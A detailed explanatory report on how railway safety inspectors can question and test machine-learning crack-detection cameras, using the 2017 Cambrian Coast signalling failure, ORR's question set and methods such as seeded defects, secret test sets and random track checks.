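Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on 2 August on lines that include the one through Altoona, Pennsylvania. Four trains derailed just west of the city in 2026, two of them after that date. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them. If that is true, a reduction in visual inspections did not cause the derailments.

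For the same reason, a good safety record there would not support the industry's case. The regulator wrote in its decision letter that data from a company that has not reduced its visual inspections cannot be used to show that reducing them is safe. When the regulator considers whether to allow further cuts after the first year, it will need results from lines where track inspectors actually came only once a week, including what they found besides bad geometry.

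## What should an inspector ask?

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the required temporary speed restrictions. One approached a level crossing near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h to give people using the crossing time to see a train coming. No accident followed. The screen in the signalling centre had shown every restriction as loaded, so a signaller who followed the checking procedure exactly would have found nothing wrong.

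*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, traces the failure to conventional software, which followed rules written by people and learned nothing from data. The incident is relevant to learning machines because safety depended on a person checking a machine's output, and an inspector could have heard honest, reassuring answers from everyone involved.

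### How the signallers' check failed

Drivers on the line read their maximum speed from a screen in the cab. A computer called the radio block centre works out each train's limits and sends them by radio. Signallers enter temporary restrictions in another system, called GEST, which passes them on to the radio block centre. In 2017 the radio block centre lost these restrictions whenever it restarted, which it did 10 to 12 times a year as a precaution when something unexpected happened. GEST then had to send them again.

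The designers knew that GEST was not reliable enough to do this by itself. It met safety integrity level 2, but controlling train speeds required level 4, so they added a human check. After each restart, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list, then click a button to let trains run again.

Late on 19 October, the part of the GEST software that sent restrictions to the radio block centre stopped working, probably because of a corrupted database. The same part updated the signallers' screen with what the radio block centre had stored. As a result, the restrictions didn't reach the trains, and the screen kept displaying the ones from before the restart, which matched the printed list and each had a green flag.

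Some invented figures illustrate how much protection this removed. Suppose GEST fails to send the restrictions at one restart in 1,000, and a signaller overlooks a missing restriction one time in 100. If the screen has a separate source of data, both errors coincide at one restart in 100,000, or about once in 9,000 years with 11 restarts a year. If the same fault stops the upload and freezes the screen, the signaller can't see that the restrictions are missing, so the failure goes unnoticed about once in 90 years.

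The designers' documents required the screen to display the current restrictions at all times, but nobody had written down that the screen's data had to take a different path from the upload. The programmers worked in a different country from the engineers who wrote the software requirements, and RAIB thinks they probably didn't know that the signallers' check depended on the separate path.

The crack camera's database has the same weakness. It includes only the cracks that the system flagged, so it appears to show that the system finds every crack, even if the system misses some.

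### ORR's 63 questions

RAIB recommended, among other things, that Network Rail, which owns the Cambrian Coast line, introduce a mandatory procedure for its part in buying safety-critical software. The British regulator, ORR, closed this recommendation in March 2023, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023).

ORR also wanted its own inspectors to ask better questions about software. Its *Invitation to Tender & Statement of Requirement*, issued in 2022, listed the Cambrian report as background and offered up to £50,000 for a set of questions, a way to grade the answers, training material and some expert help. The questions had to cover what railway companies know about their suppliers' software, and to suit inspectors who understood risk assessment and safety management but might have very little experience with software.

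The starting point was a code of practice on cyber security and safety from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body. It contains 15 principles, each with indicators of good practice. The Department for Transport, not ORR, enforces cyber security law on the railways. But ORR considers security risks hard to separate from the risks of badly designed software, and it expects companies to manage both through their safety management systems.

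ORR turned the principles into challenge questions and linked the questions to its Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3), which inspectors already use to grade how well a company manages health and safety. RM3 has 26 criteria and five levels, so an inspector can grade an answer on a scale instead of just accepting or rejecting it. For example, a company might get a low grade if nobody knows who approves a new version of the crack finder, a middle grade if a named manager approves it, and a high grade if she can also explain why she rejected the last version.

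The finished tool has 63 questions in seven areas: leadership; governance and the safety management system; system safety and interfaces; risk assessment; system architecture; supply chain; and competence. ORR first tested it in an inspection of East Midlands trains and then began several more inspections. In its announcement, ORR did not list the questions or say whether they uncovered anything an ordinary inspection would have missed, which another regulator would want to know before copying the tool.

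None of the seven areas specifically covers the data a model learned from or what people do with its output, although an inspector could raise both under risk assessment. ORR's *Invitation to Tender (ITT) and Statement of Requirement* (2025) invites bids to help with a first digital safety strategy, which is also meant to cover AI.

RM3 also grades a company's management rather than its machines, so the company with the crack-detection camera could earn a high grade for orderly records while the system misses 150 defects in every 1,000.

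### Two French lists and an audit catalogue

Cebulski's 2019 paper lists six questions for auditors to ask about an algorithm. Is it transparent enough for its users to improve it? Are people likely to use it in a socially acceptable way? Could it create or exploit human weaknesses? Does it serve a misleading purpose or rest on bad assumptions? Are there signs of bias or incompetence in its design? Does it adequately indicate how it reaches its recommendations and how much confidence they deserve?

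These are good subjects, but most of the questions call for a yes or no answer. A manager who is asked "Is the algorithm sufficiently transparent?" will naturally say yes, and the inspector will have learned little.

The sixteen questions in EPSF's 2023 note have the opposite problem. They are much more precise, but EPSF wrote them as open problems in authorisation, so in some cases nobody had a full answer. It groups them under its four requirements:

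| Requirement | Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrable accuracy | Q1.1–Q1.7 | Representative training data, suitable design, quality of training, number of tests, programming languages, secure hardware, monitoring in use |
| Lasting accuracy | Q2.1–Q2.3 | Changes to sensors, changes on the line, periodic review |
| Reproducible behaviour | Q3.1–Q3.3 | Freezing the model, which data to record, how to store them securely |
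| People who can judge the output | Q4.1–Q4.3 | Training, whether the system can recognise unsuitable conditions, independent tools |

An inspector can use many of these questions with small changes. Q1.1 is about how anyone can demonstrate that the training data represent the real world. She can instead ask which conditions on this line are missing from the training pictures, and a competent engineer should be able to name some.

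Public auditors outside the railways have worked on the same problem. The national audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK wrote a joint paper, which AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020) dates to November 2020. Norway's office led the work because public auditors had little guidance, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The joint paper's audit catalogue suggests topics based on risks and gives methods for testing them, and a spreadsheet guides the auditor through the audit. Users need some knowledge of quantitative methods but don't have to be machine learning experts, according to AI Standards Hub.

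The catalogue's main advantage over the French lists is that it combines topics with tests. But it expects more of its users than ORR could expect of its inspectors. Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* says it draws on research, audits of ordinary software and pilot audits of machine learning. Experience was limited, however, and Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) wrote that it was not coming across many examples of machine learning in public decision-making.

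The catalogue is for algorithms that government agencies use, often to make decisions about people. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, in INTOSAI Journal, describes a related Dutch framework from 2021 with norms for governance, privacy, the model and its data. Pictures of rails raise few privacy concerns, but a missed detection is much more serious on a railway than in most government offices.

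The questions below, in five groups, combine these lists with the lessons of the Cambrian incident. They leave out programming languages and secure hardware, which specialists can examine better during authorisation. Each question requires a fact, an example or a record, so a simple yes is not enough. The inspector should put some of them to several people separately. ORR's *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025) reports that testing has missed software errors, in some cases where companies had not made clear who was responsible for assurance. If the railway company and the supplier each believe that the other checks the labels, an inspector will discover the mistake only by asking both.

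### Purpose and limits

Companies often describe a system like the crack camera as an aid, which suggests that nothing depends on it. The best way to test this is to ask what has changed since the company introduced it. If track inspectors now walk a line half as often, the system has become a safety barrier, however the company classified it in the original risk assessment.

| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence | Weak answer |
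|---|---|---|---|
| Which checks have you reduced or stopped since the system came into use? | Head of maintenance | Inspection rosters from before and after | "It only supports our staff." |
| When was the system last outside its scope of use, and who examined the track instead? | Maintenance planner | Weather and fault logs, matched with inspection records | "It works in all conditions." |
| Which wrong output is the most dangerous, and how often do you accept it? | Safety manager | A limit on missed detections for each kind of defect | "It is 97% accurate." |

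EPSF's Q4.2 follows up on the second question by asking whether a system could reliably recognise that it is outside its normal conditions. If the camera system cannot detect that snow has covered the rails, someone has to notice and stop relying on its results.

### Data and labels

Cebulski warns that people who build models often confuse correlation with causation. Suppose track inspectors sprayed paint beside every crack they found, and the company later trained its model on photographs of those rails. The model could learn to recognise the paint. It would do very well on test pictures from the same lines but badly on the undiscovered cracks it is meant to find.

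| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided that these pictures show sound rail, and had anyone examined the rail? | Data engineer, then a track inspector | The history of 20 "sound" labels that the inspector picks herself | "The labels come from our maintenance database." |
| Which conditions or kinds of crack are rare in the training pictures? | Supplier's engineer | Counts by line, season, light and kind of crack | "We used two million pictures." |
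| How do the test pictures differ from the training pictures? | Supplier's engineer | Dates and locations of both sets | "We kept them in separate folders." |

The weak answers in this table could all be true. But two million pictures may include only a handful of faint cracks, and separate folders don't help much if neighbouring pictures of the same crack are in both.

### Human use

An inspector should put these questions to the people who work with the machine every day, preferably without their manager in the room. They include Cebulski's question about human weaknesses and EPSF's questions about training and independent tools. The Cambrian incident is a reason to also ask where a screen gets its data.

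| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did you last disagree with the system, and what happened next? | Planner or track inspector | The record of that case | "It's nearly always right." |
| How would you notice something that the system had missed? | Planner or track inspector | A source of information that doesn't depend on the system | "We train our staff to stay alert." |
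| Which faults could affect both the machine and the screen on which you check it? | Company's engineer and the supplier | A diagram of the data paths, with an analysis of shared failures | "The screen displays the live status." |

If a planner cannot answer the second question because she has no other information, an inspector should record this as a finding about the design of her job, not as a gap in her training.

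On the Cambrian line, the human operators included drivers as well as signallers. Drivers must read about temporary restrictions in a weekly notice and report any that the cab screen does not display. Three drivers travelled the line that morning without reporting a problem before a fourth reported one. RAIB observes that staff rely heavily on the displayed speed, which may override what they remember from the notice. A company that names its drivers as an extra safeguard should therefore be able to show how often they have reported missing restrictions.

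### Change

Companies usually keep records of software updates, so an inspector can learn more by asking about other changes, such as a new camera housing or timetable.

| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is on each train today? | Company's engineer and the supplier, separately | Two lists that agree | "They all have the latest one." |
| What has changed around the model since you last measured its accuracy? | Workshop, track and operations managers | Change records, with the model engineers' response to each | "We haven't touched the software." |
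| Who else uses this product, and what have they changed? | Supplier | A list of faults and modifications from other customers | "It's proven in three countries." |

The last question is whether users elsewhere have found and fixed an omission that the local system still has. Richard Brown, an inspector at RAIB, suggests it because of the Cambrian case (Brown (2021), in *Investigating Software Failures*). The British system was based on one that the supplier was developing for a high-speed line in France. During that project, the engineers changed the French radio block centre so that it kept temporary restrictions through a restart. They did this because the signallers there had no GEST screen, but the change also removed the danger that later appeared in Wales. Network Rail didn't know about the change.

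### Failure

An inspector who had asked whether GEST reported its faults could have been told, truthfully, that it did. It produced an error message when it was in the faulty state, at least in the laboratory tests after the incident. But on the night of the incident, the message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. RAIB doubts that the staff would have understood it, because neither their training nor the manual mentioned it.

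| Question | Whom to ask | Evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the system stopped finding cracks tonight, who would notice, and when? | Planner and control room staff | The last real or practice alarm and the response to it | "It would display an error." |
| If a rail broke tomorrow, what could you give the investigators? | Company's engineer | The pictures, model version, output and planner's decision for a date the inspector picks | "Everything is in the cloud." |
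| Who can take the system out of use, and who would inspect the track the next day? | Head of maintenance | A written authority and a roster with enough people | "We would call the supplier." |

The question about a broken rail covers EPSF's Q3.2 and Q3.3. A company can record the raw camera image, the processed version that enters the model, or both. EPSF wants the company to justify its choice, because a fault in the processing might not be visible in a recording of the processed image.

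Data can also disappear in the rush to restore service. Technicians on the Cambrian line deleted GEST's database and overwrote its event logs because nobody had told them what to save. Without that data, RAIB could never confirm that a corrupted database had caused the failure.

### An afternoon with the crack camera

Suppose an inspector takes these questions to the company with the crack camera. She first asks the maintenance manager how he would find out about a crack the system had missed. He shows her a chart with a detection rate of 100% for the past year. She points out that the chart includes only cracks that somebody found, and repeats the question. "A track inspector would see it," he says. She asks when that last happened. After some searching, he finds a report from fourteen months ago about a crack beside a weld. Two months later, the company halved the number of inspection walks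 on the line because the camera was doing so well.

The data engineer explains that a picture is labelled "sound" if the database has no repair recorded at that location. The inspector picks one of these pictures and asks whether anyone had looked at the rail. The engineer can't tell, because the database has no field for that.

The planner has only seen pictures that the system flagged. But when the inspector asks about the last time she disagreed with the system, she says it raises many false alarms on wet rails, so she usually leaves those flags until the next dry day. Her colleagues do the same. This practice is not in the procedure, and the manager has never heard of it.

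The supplier's engineer explains by telephone that the training pictures are confidential, so the inspector asks only how many of them show faint cracks in poor light. A week later, the engineer replies that eleven do.

The inspector has evidence of only one crack that the system missed, and the report is more than a year old. But she has learned that the company would probably not know about any others, that the planners have an unwritten rule for wet weather, and that the model had very little chance to learn to recognize one kind of crack. These findings would justify recording an area of concern and asking the company to examine some track that the system had not flagged. A review of the written procedures would have revealed none of them, and everyone she spoke to was honest and fairly competent.

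### Where questioning fails

An inspector also needs to check that the answer to a question is adequate. Before the Cambrian system entered service, the independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, noticed that it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. It classed this as its most serious category of issue and asked for the report. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, replied that no safety case for the product existed because its French client had not required one. Instead, it sent the client's comments on a document about the whole French signalling system. The assessor accepted these and closed the issue. RAIB later concluded that the supplier's safety documents were not an adequate substitute for the missing safety case.

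Before the interview, an inspector can write down what evidence would settle each question. If the company sends something else, she can then treat the question as unanswered.

People can also be sincerely wrong. Ansaldo STS saw no need to give the Cambrian line the improved French memory because it believed that the signallers' check was reliable. If an inspector had asked whether the screen always displayed what the radio block centre held, the supplier would probably have said yes and produced the written requirement. The test meant to verify that requirement did not cover a failure in part of the software. Questions work well when somebody knows about a problem, or when the inspector can get people to realise that nobody has checked, but not when everyone shares a mistaken belief and has a document to support it.

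A more ordinary difficulty is that once the questions are public, consultants can sell model answers. Cebulski worried that manufacturers would build machines to pass the regulator's tests, and companies could prepare for interviews in the same way. Brown has a similar concern that commercial bias can lead safety cases to justify a product instead of exposing its hazards. Some preparation is welcome, because a manager who has to draft an answer about missed cracks may discover that nobody looks for them. To get past prepared answers, the inspector can ask for the most recent example, talk to a planner on the night shift, and choose the date or the picture herself, because it is much harder to rehearse twenty cases that nobody knows in advance.

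Suppliers may refuse to answer. They have legitimate reasons to protect their training data and designs, but an inspector rarely needs either. Counts of pictures, error rates by condition, version histories and lists of known faults reveal little to a competitor. The railway company can require them in the contract, which is easier before it signs. If the company can't tell the inspector how often the system misses a crack because the supplier won't say, that is a finding against the company, because EU law requires it to monitor its suppliers' safety performance.

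Even a cooperative supplier may be unable to answer an inspector's questions. RAIB reports that everyone involved in the Cambrian investigation cooperated freely, but so little information survived from the original design work that Hitachi STS, which had taken over the supplier, had to reverse-engineer its own software to find out how it worked.

The staff at Machynlleth eventually stopped relying on the GEST screen alone. At first they entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train to confirm them. Later they checked the upload against a separate data logger. According to Brown, that logger had correctly recorded in 2017 that the restrictions were missing, while GEST's own log wrongly listed them as loaded. An inspector who knew about both logs could have compared them without having to question anyone.

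## Which tests and records would let an inspector check the answers?

The Cambrian line happened to have a second logger, but most systems have no independent record to compare with the first. At the company with the crack camera, the inspector learned that nobody would notice a missed crack, but the company couldn't tell her how many the system misses. To find out, she needs tests, or records that somebody chose to keep before anything went wrong.

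ORR (2026) wants the use of AI on Britain's railways to remain "transparent, governable, auditable". Six methods could make the last of these possible, though few of them are established in railway supervision:

| Method | What it measures | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded event | What the machine did in one case | EPSF wants it as a condition of authorisation |
| Secret test set | The machine's miss rate on unfamiliar cases | Proposal for learned models; US railways have a test track with known defects |
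| Seeded test | The joint miss rate | Airport baggage screening; proposal for railways |
| Parallel running | Differences between an old and a new version | Other software industries; proposal for railway supervision |
| Random checks of places the machine called sound | Missed defects on real track | Proposal, though the US regulator checked track itself during its trials |
| Work without the machine | The skill that people still have | Proposal |

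### Replaying an event

If a rail breaks, investigators will want to know whether the camera system failed. To find out, they can replay the event. According to EPSF, this requires having the system in the same state as at the time and the data that went into it.

To preserve the system's state, the company has to keep the model's learned values, the software that prepares the pictures, and the threshold above which the system reports a crack. The hardware can matter too, because another processor may round numbers slightly differently and miss a crack that the original barely flagged.

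EPSF doesn't specify where in the processing chain to record the input. The company could save each picture as it leaves the camera, partway through processing, or just before it enters the model. Suppose the software crops the pictures and cuts off the edge of the rail where the crack is. If the company saved only the cropped picture, a replay would produce "no crack" again and nobody could see why. Investigators could find the mistake if the company had kept both the original picture and the old cropping software. It is probably safest to save the original together with a short digital fingerprint of the processed version, so that investigators can confirm they have recreated the same input.

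An inspector can use replay without waiting for an accident. She picks an ordinary day and a stretch of line, the company runs that day's pictures through the version of the system that was in service, and she compares the new outputs with the stored ones. If they differ, the company either doesn't know which version was running or hasn't kept everything that affects the result. After a rail break, investigators can replay every earlier pass over the spot to find when the crack first became visible and whether the system flagged it. The company should also store what the planner's screen displayed and what the planner decided, because the planner may have set aside a correct flag.

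EPSF distinguishes three settings in which people must judge a system's output. The first is when specialists analyse an event later or inspectors carry out an audit, and they have time to call in outside experts. The second is immediately after an accident, when a team must quickly decide whether it suspects the system, because the railway may have to suspend every identical one. A company that has never practised a replay is unlikely to manage one in that time. The third is live use, where a planner who can wait an hour might benefit from a replay, but a driver needs some other way to check the output within seconds.

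The main cost is storage. A train that covers 1,000 km a day and takes a one-megabyte picture of every metre of track produces a terabyte daily. If a company saved space by keeping only the flagged pictures, nobody could replay those of a missed crack. EPSF asks for recordings over "a sufficiently long period". For cracks, that period has to be longer than a crack takes to grow from visible to dangerous.

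EPSF also asks how to store the data securely, as trains already do with the Juridical Recording Unit, their version of an aircraft's black box. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) proposes signed packets of evidence and logs that make later changes detectable. This would help expose a company that altered its records, but it would not have corrected GEST's log on the Cambrian line, which was already wrong when the system wrote it.

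Replay's main weakness is that it explains one case without showing how often such cases occur. It also works only for events that someone has noticed.

### A test set that suppliers never see

To measure how often the machine misses cracks, the regulator or an independent body could collect a secret set of pictures of cracked and sound rails. People would first have to establish the condition of each rail without using the camera. The supplier would submit a frozen model to be run on the pictures and would learn only the rates of missed cracks and false alarms. Testing every new version on the same pictures would show whether retraining had made the model worse at finding faint cracks.

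American railways have had something similar for other inspection equipment since 1997. FRA (1999) describes a test track where detector cars run over known flaws, built for a programme sponsored jointly by the regulator and the industry. According to MxV Rail (2023), railway companies supplied the rails after finding defects in them during in-service inspections. The defects are therefore real, but the collection leaves out any kind that existing techniques always miss.

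Suppliers use the wider test site both to develop equipment and to test it blind on catalogued flaws, the trade magazine Railway Track & Structures reports. A supplier that returns often enough could tune its equipment to those particular flaws, so the collection has to change from time to time. The regulator, FRA, has paid for some of this work by funding a redevelopment of the test track, and FRA (2022) describes the expansion of a library of standard defect samples.

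Even a test set that stays secret becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a supplier submits 20 versions, each of which has a true miss rate of 5%, and the set contains 100 cracks. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is about an even chance that at least one version will miss no more than one crack. The supplier could then advertise that version as missing only 1%. To prevent this, the body can limit the number of submissions and keep adding pictures.

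The pictures also have to come from the railway that will use the system. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, took two models trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at others. At Stanford, one model was still fairly good at ranking patients with fluid in the lungs above those without it. But the researchers had set its threshold with data from the first hospital, and it flagged fewer than 1% of the patients with fluid at Stanford, compared with 42% at the first hospital. A crack finder could fail in the same way on a railway with different cameras, so the test must use the threshold the company will use in service.

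Most of the expense comes from finding enough defects and verifying them for each type of camera. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the model, not the condition of the camera on the train or what the planner does with the result.

### Hidden defects for person and machine together

A seeded test measures the joint miss rate directly. Airports use a form of it called threat image projection, in which software inserts a fictional threat, such as a weapon, into the X-ray of a harmless bag. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) describes how the results help monitor individual screeners and plan their training.

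For the crack camera, a tester would add pictures of known cracks to the model's input, so that both the model and the human planner have a chance to miss them. The tester would record whether the company would have acted on each picture, and reveal the test before a crew sets out. If the planner sees only flagged pictures, every test crack that the model misses counts as a joint miss. The tester must also remove the test pictures from the company's database, or they will end up in its defect statistics and training data.

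The number of seeds depends on how certain the regulator wants to be. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the person and machine would find each seeded defect with probability 0.95. The probability that they find all of 59 defects is then

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.0485$$

A pair with a 5% joint miss rate would therefore pass this test less than one time in twenty, and a worse pair would pass less often. With 58 defects, the pair with the 5% rate would pass slightly more than one time in twenty, so the test needs at least 59.

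If the regulator allows one miss, it has to add the probability of exactly one miss, which could happen at any of the $n$ defects:

$$0.95^{n} + n \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. A longer test costs more but is fairer to a good pair:

| Misses allowed | Seeded defects needed | Chance that a pair with a true joint miss rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
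| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The regulator has to choose one of these tests beforehand. If a company that missed one of 59 defects could continue to 93, a pair with a 5% joint miss rate would pass about 7.5% of the time. A stricter limit needs many more seeded defects. To show that the joint miss rate is below 1%, the pair would have to find 299 without a miss.

This arithmetic works only if the seeds resemble a random selection of real defects. If 15% of real cracks are faint, and the pair misses 40% of those and 2% of the obvious ones, its joint miss rate is 7.7%. With 59 seeds in the same mixture, it would pass less than 1% of the time, but with 59 obvious cracks it would pass 30% of the time. A company that takes seeds from its own database will tend to choose obvious cracks, because the camera found most of the cracks recorded there. The regulator could avoid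 this by requiring a separate test with 59 faint cracks.

The seeds also have to look real. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016) recommends matching an inserted threat's magnification and noise to the rest of the image. If a crack is copied from a sharper photograph, the model or the planner could detect the difference in sharpness rather than the crack itself.

The tester should spread the 59 seeded cracks over weeks, shifts and people. If they all appeared in one morning, the planner would soon suspect a test, and one planner's results reveal little about her colleagues. Threat image projection also makes screeners more vigilant, according to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection*. This is welcome, but it means that the result applies to staff who expect tests and may be too optimistic once the tests stop.

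Railways have some experience with testing staff. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires US railway companies to test periodically whether staff follow the operating rules. Under the text published by FindLaw, an officer must review the results and accident data every quarter and adjust the tests. FRA has also funded a study of how well people with ultrasonic probes confirm rail defects. Their judgement matters because FRA (2014) gives track owners four hours to verify certain suspected defects. A seeded test would extend this testing to cracks that the machine never reports.

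The main weakness of inserted pictures is that they bypass the camera, so the test would miss a dirty lens. To test the camera as well, the company could install a cracked rail on a closed siding or a test track, but not on track used by passenger trains.

### Running a new version alongside the old one

Before a new version goes into service, the company can give it the same pictures as the current one and store its outputs without letting anyone act on them. The company can then send track inspectors to the places where the two versions disagree. Suppose the new version flags 40 places that the old one does not, and the old one flags 60 that the new one does not. If the track inspectors find 12 cracks among the 40 and three among the 60, the new version has found nine more cracks than the old one. The regulator's inspector should still ask about the three cracks it missed, because if all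 of them were beside welds, the new version may have a weakness that the old one lacked.

The method requires fairly few visits, since only disagreements need checking, and it tests the new version with the railway's own cameras and in its own weather. But a crack that both versions miss causes no disagreement, and a new version trained on the old one's records is likely to miss many of the same cracks. The trial also can't show how planners will react to the new version, because they have not seen its output.

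### Visiting places that the machine called sound

In the earlier example, the camera missed 100 of the 1,000 cracks. To estimate the number of missed cracks, a tester randomly selects places that the camera did not flag and sends track inspectors to check them. The inspectors aren't told what the system reported.

Missed cracks are rare, so an inspector would need many random visits to find them. On a line with 100,000 unflagged places, of which 100 are cracked, 1,000 random visits would find one crack on average, with a 37% chance of finding none.

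The tester can improve these odds by visiting more of the places that the model almost flagged. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a missed finding lay closer to the model's threshold than a correct negative in roughly 70–84% of comparisons. If half of the 100 cracks were in 5,000 places near the threshold, 1,000 visits there would find about ten. Those visits would cover one fifth of the 5,000 places, so the tester would multiply by five to estimate 50 missed cracks among them. The tester still needs to visit some of the other 95,000 places to find cracks where the model was confident that the track was sound.

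Human checkers can also miss cracks, which makes the estimate too low. Ultrasonic equipment could provide a second check, but FRA (2022) notes that surface damage can make defects underneath hard to detect.

### Working without the machine

The company can check whether track inspectors have kept their skills by hiding the system's flags for selected stretches of track and having the inspectors search unaided. The system keeps running, so a supervisor can compare the results afterwards and send a crew to anything the inspectors missed. This test also needs seeded defects, because the comparison won't show cracks that both the inspectors and the system missed.

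The company should run the first such test before it introduces the system, since it can't recreate that baseline later. Each round would need roughly 290 known defects to have an 80% chance of revealing a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 70%. That is too many to test one person on, so the method can reveal a decline across the workforce but can't show which track inspector needs more practice.

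The sessions take up working time. Their main weakness is that track inspectors who know the machine is off will probably concentrate harder than they would during an unexpected breakdown at the end of a long shift.

### What to monitor between visits

An inspector may come once a year, while a camera can go wrong in a week. EPSF requires a monitoring process for this reason but does not specify indicators. A railway company could report the following every month:

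| Indicator | Source | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks found by other means where the camera had passed, with the number of checks | Track inspectors, ultrasonic runs, broken rails | It falls if the company checks less often |
| Joint miss rate on seeded defects | Seeded tests | It is too low if the seeds are obvious |
| Share of pictures flagged | The camera system | A fall can mean better track or a worse camera |
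| Share of flags that planners reject | The camera system | A low share can mean good flags or uncritical planners |
| Changes to cameras, software and track | Workshop and version records | Staff may leave out changes that seem irrelevant |

Figures from the loop's own records can look good while the system gets worse. If a lens slowly clouds over, the system flags fewer places and crews repair fewer cracks, so the track appears to be improving in the monthly report. A steady number of flags does not prove that the system works, but the figures are still useful as early warnings. For example, a sudden fall in flags the day after a workshop replaced a camera is a good reason to investigate.

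The model's own confidence needs similar caution. Chapagai and colleagues recommend basing monitoring on it because it was usually the best available sign of an error. At the Vietnamese hospitals, 57% of one model's flags were wrong. Of the half it was most confident about, 42% were still wrong. Confidence can therefore help a company decide what to check first, but it can't reliably replace the checks.

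The regulator and the company should agree in advance on what triggers a visit. For example, if the company seeds 50 defects a month and the agreed joint miss rate is 2%, it should expect one miss a month. If four misses in a month trigger a visit, a company that keeps to 2% would cause a false alarm about once in five years. If its joint miss rate rose to 10%, it would have a 75% chance of triggering a visit each month. If the rate rose only to 5%, the monthly chance would be 24%, so the rise would take about four months to catch on average.

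Some events should trigger a visit on their own, such as a broken rail where the camera had recently found nothing, or a month without a report. The regulator can also set consequences that apply automatically, as the US waiver does when geometry defects exceed its limits.

### How far explanation tools help

EPSF also wants event analysts to be able to explain why the model produced a particular result. For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most influenced the output. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railway suppliers already use such tools for models that recognise signals or damaged wheels. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that explanation tools could give regulators an audit trail for certification, because they can show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on coincidences.

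An experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) supports this hope up to a point. It added a small white marker to the corner of every training picture of a car, but not to pictures of cats. The model then classified 98% of marked test pictures correctly, but only 63% of unmarked ones. A mapping method called Grad-CAM highlighted the marker in every marked picture, so anyone who knew to look for a shortcut would have found it. But Grad-CAM also highlighted the empty corner in 92% of unmarked pictures, compared with 56% for a simpler method.

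If a crack finder had learned to recognise a track inspector's paint, that could show up in the same way. But the difference between 98% and 63% would have revealed the shortcut without any map. If an inspector suspects that the model relies on paint, she can ask the company to test it on cracks without paint.

Maps have done worse at identifying individual mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues examined 303,768 decisions by each of their two models, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, and tested whether this separated correct flags from wrong ones. On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the hospital where the models had trained, the maps scored 0.48 and 0.52, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.65. Adding the maps to confidence-based measures never improved the score by more than 0.011. For one model, it made error detection worse at the Vietnamese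 hospitals, because the relation between maps and mistakes was reversed there. A computer scored these maps, and an expert looking at them might notice more, but the result gives an inspector no reason to accept a plausible map as evidence that a flag is right.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that nearly identical inputs often led to different explanations, and that different tools ranked the important features differently. This happened even with a very accurate model.

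A supplier could choose the explanation that suits it best. A "counterfactual" explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. After a missed crack, it might be true both that the model would have flagged the crack in brighter light and that it would have flagged it away from a weld. The supplier could. offer only the first explanation, which attributes the miss to the weather, and leave out the second, which points to a gap in the training data. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, found that auditors can rarely detect such a choice, even with full access to the procedure. They recommend reproducible, standardised procedures instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards. An inspector would therefore fix the tool and its settings before anyone sees the results,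 and choose the pictures herself.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues go further and argue that the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation at present is to use a model simple enough to understand directly, such as a decision tree. Such a model may be able to handle a few sensor readings, but it can hardly find cracks in photographs. For the crack camera, an explanation is best used as a lead to check. If a map suggests that the model relies on the ballast instead of the rail, the company can cover the ballast in the picture and run the model again.

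### Companies that prepare for the test

A machine can end up fitted to the tests on purpose, as Cebulski feared, or by accident. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* reports that some researchers already train detection software on inserted threats because pictures of real ones are scarce. If a railway company trained its next model on its seeded cracks, the model might learn to pass every seeded test by recognising traces of the editing, much as the car model learned the white marker, and still miss real cracks on the line.

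Random visits to unflagged track are the hardest test for a company to prepare for, because they use the railway itself. The company can do well only by missing few cracks, unless it picks the places or tells the track inspectors what the camera found. A secret test set protects well against preparation as long as it stays secret and its owner keeps adding pictures. Seeded tests protect well only if somebody outside the company chooses the seeds and the dates.

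Parallel running offers little protection because the company controls the trial and decides which disagreements to investigate. A company can also make replay useless by keeping incomplete records, although replay sets no score for a manufacturer to aim for. If sessions without the machine are announced, staff may rehearse for them, but this does little harm because the sessions are partly meant to give staff practice.

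The best-protected method takes the most work. A track inspector who can examine ten places a day would need 100 working days for 1,000 visits, and few regulators could spare that much time for one company. The regulator could instead choose the places, leave most of the visits to the company, and repeat a few unannounced to check that somebody had looked at the rail.

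## When does an updated model need fresh approval?

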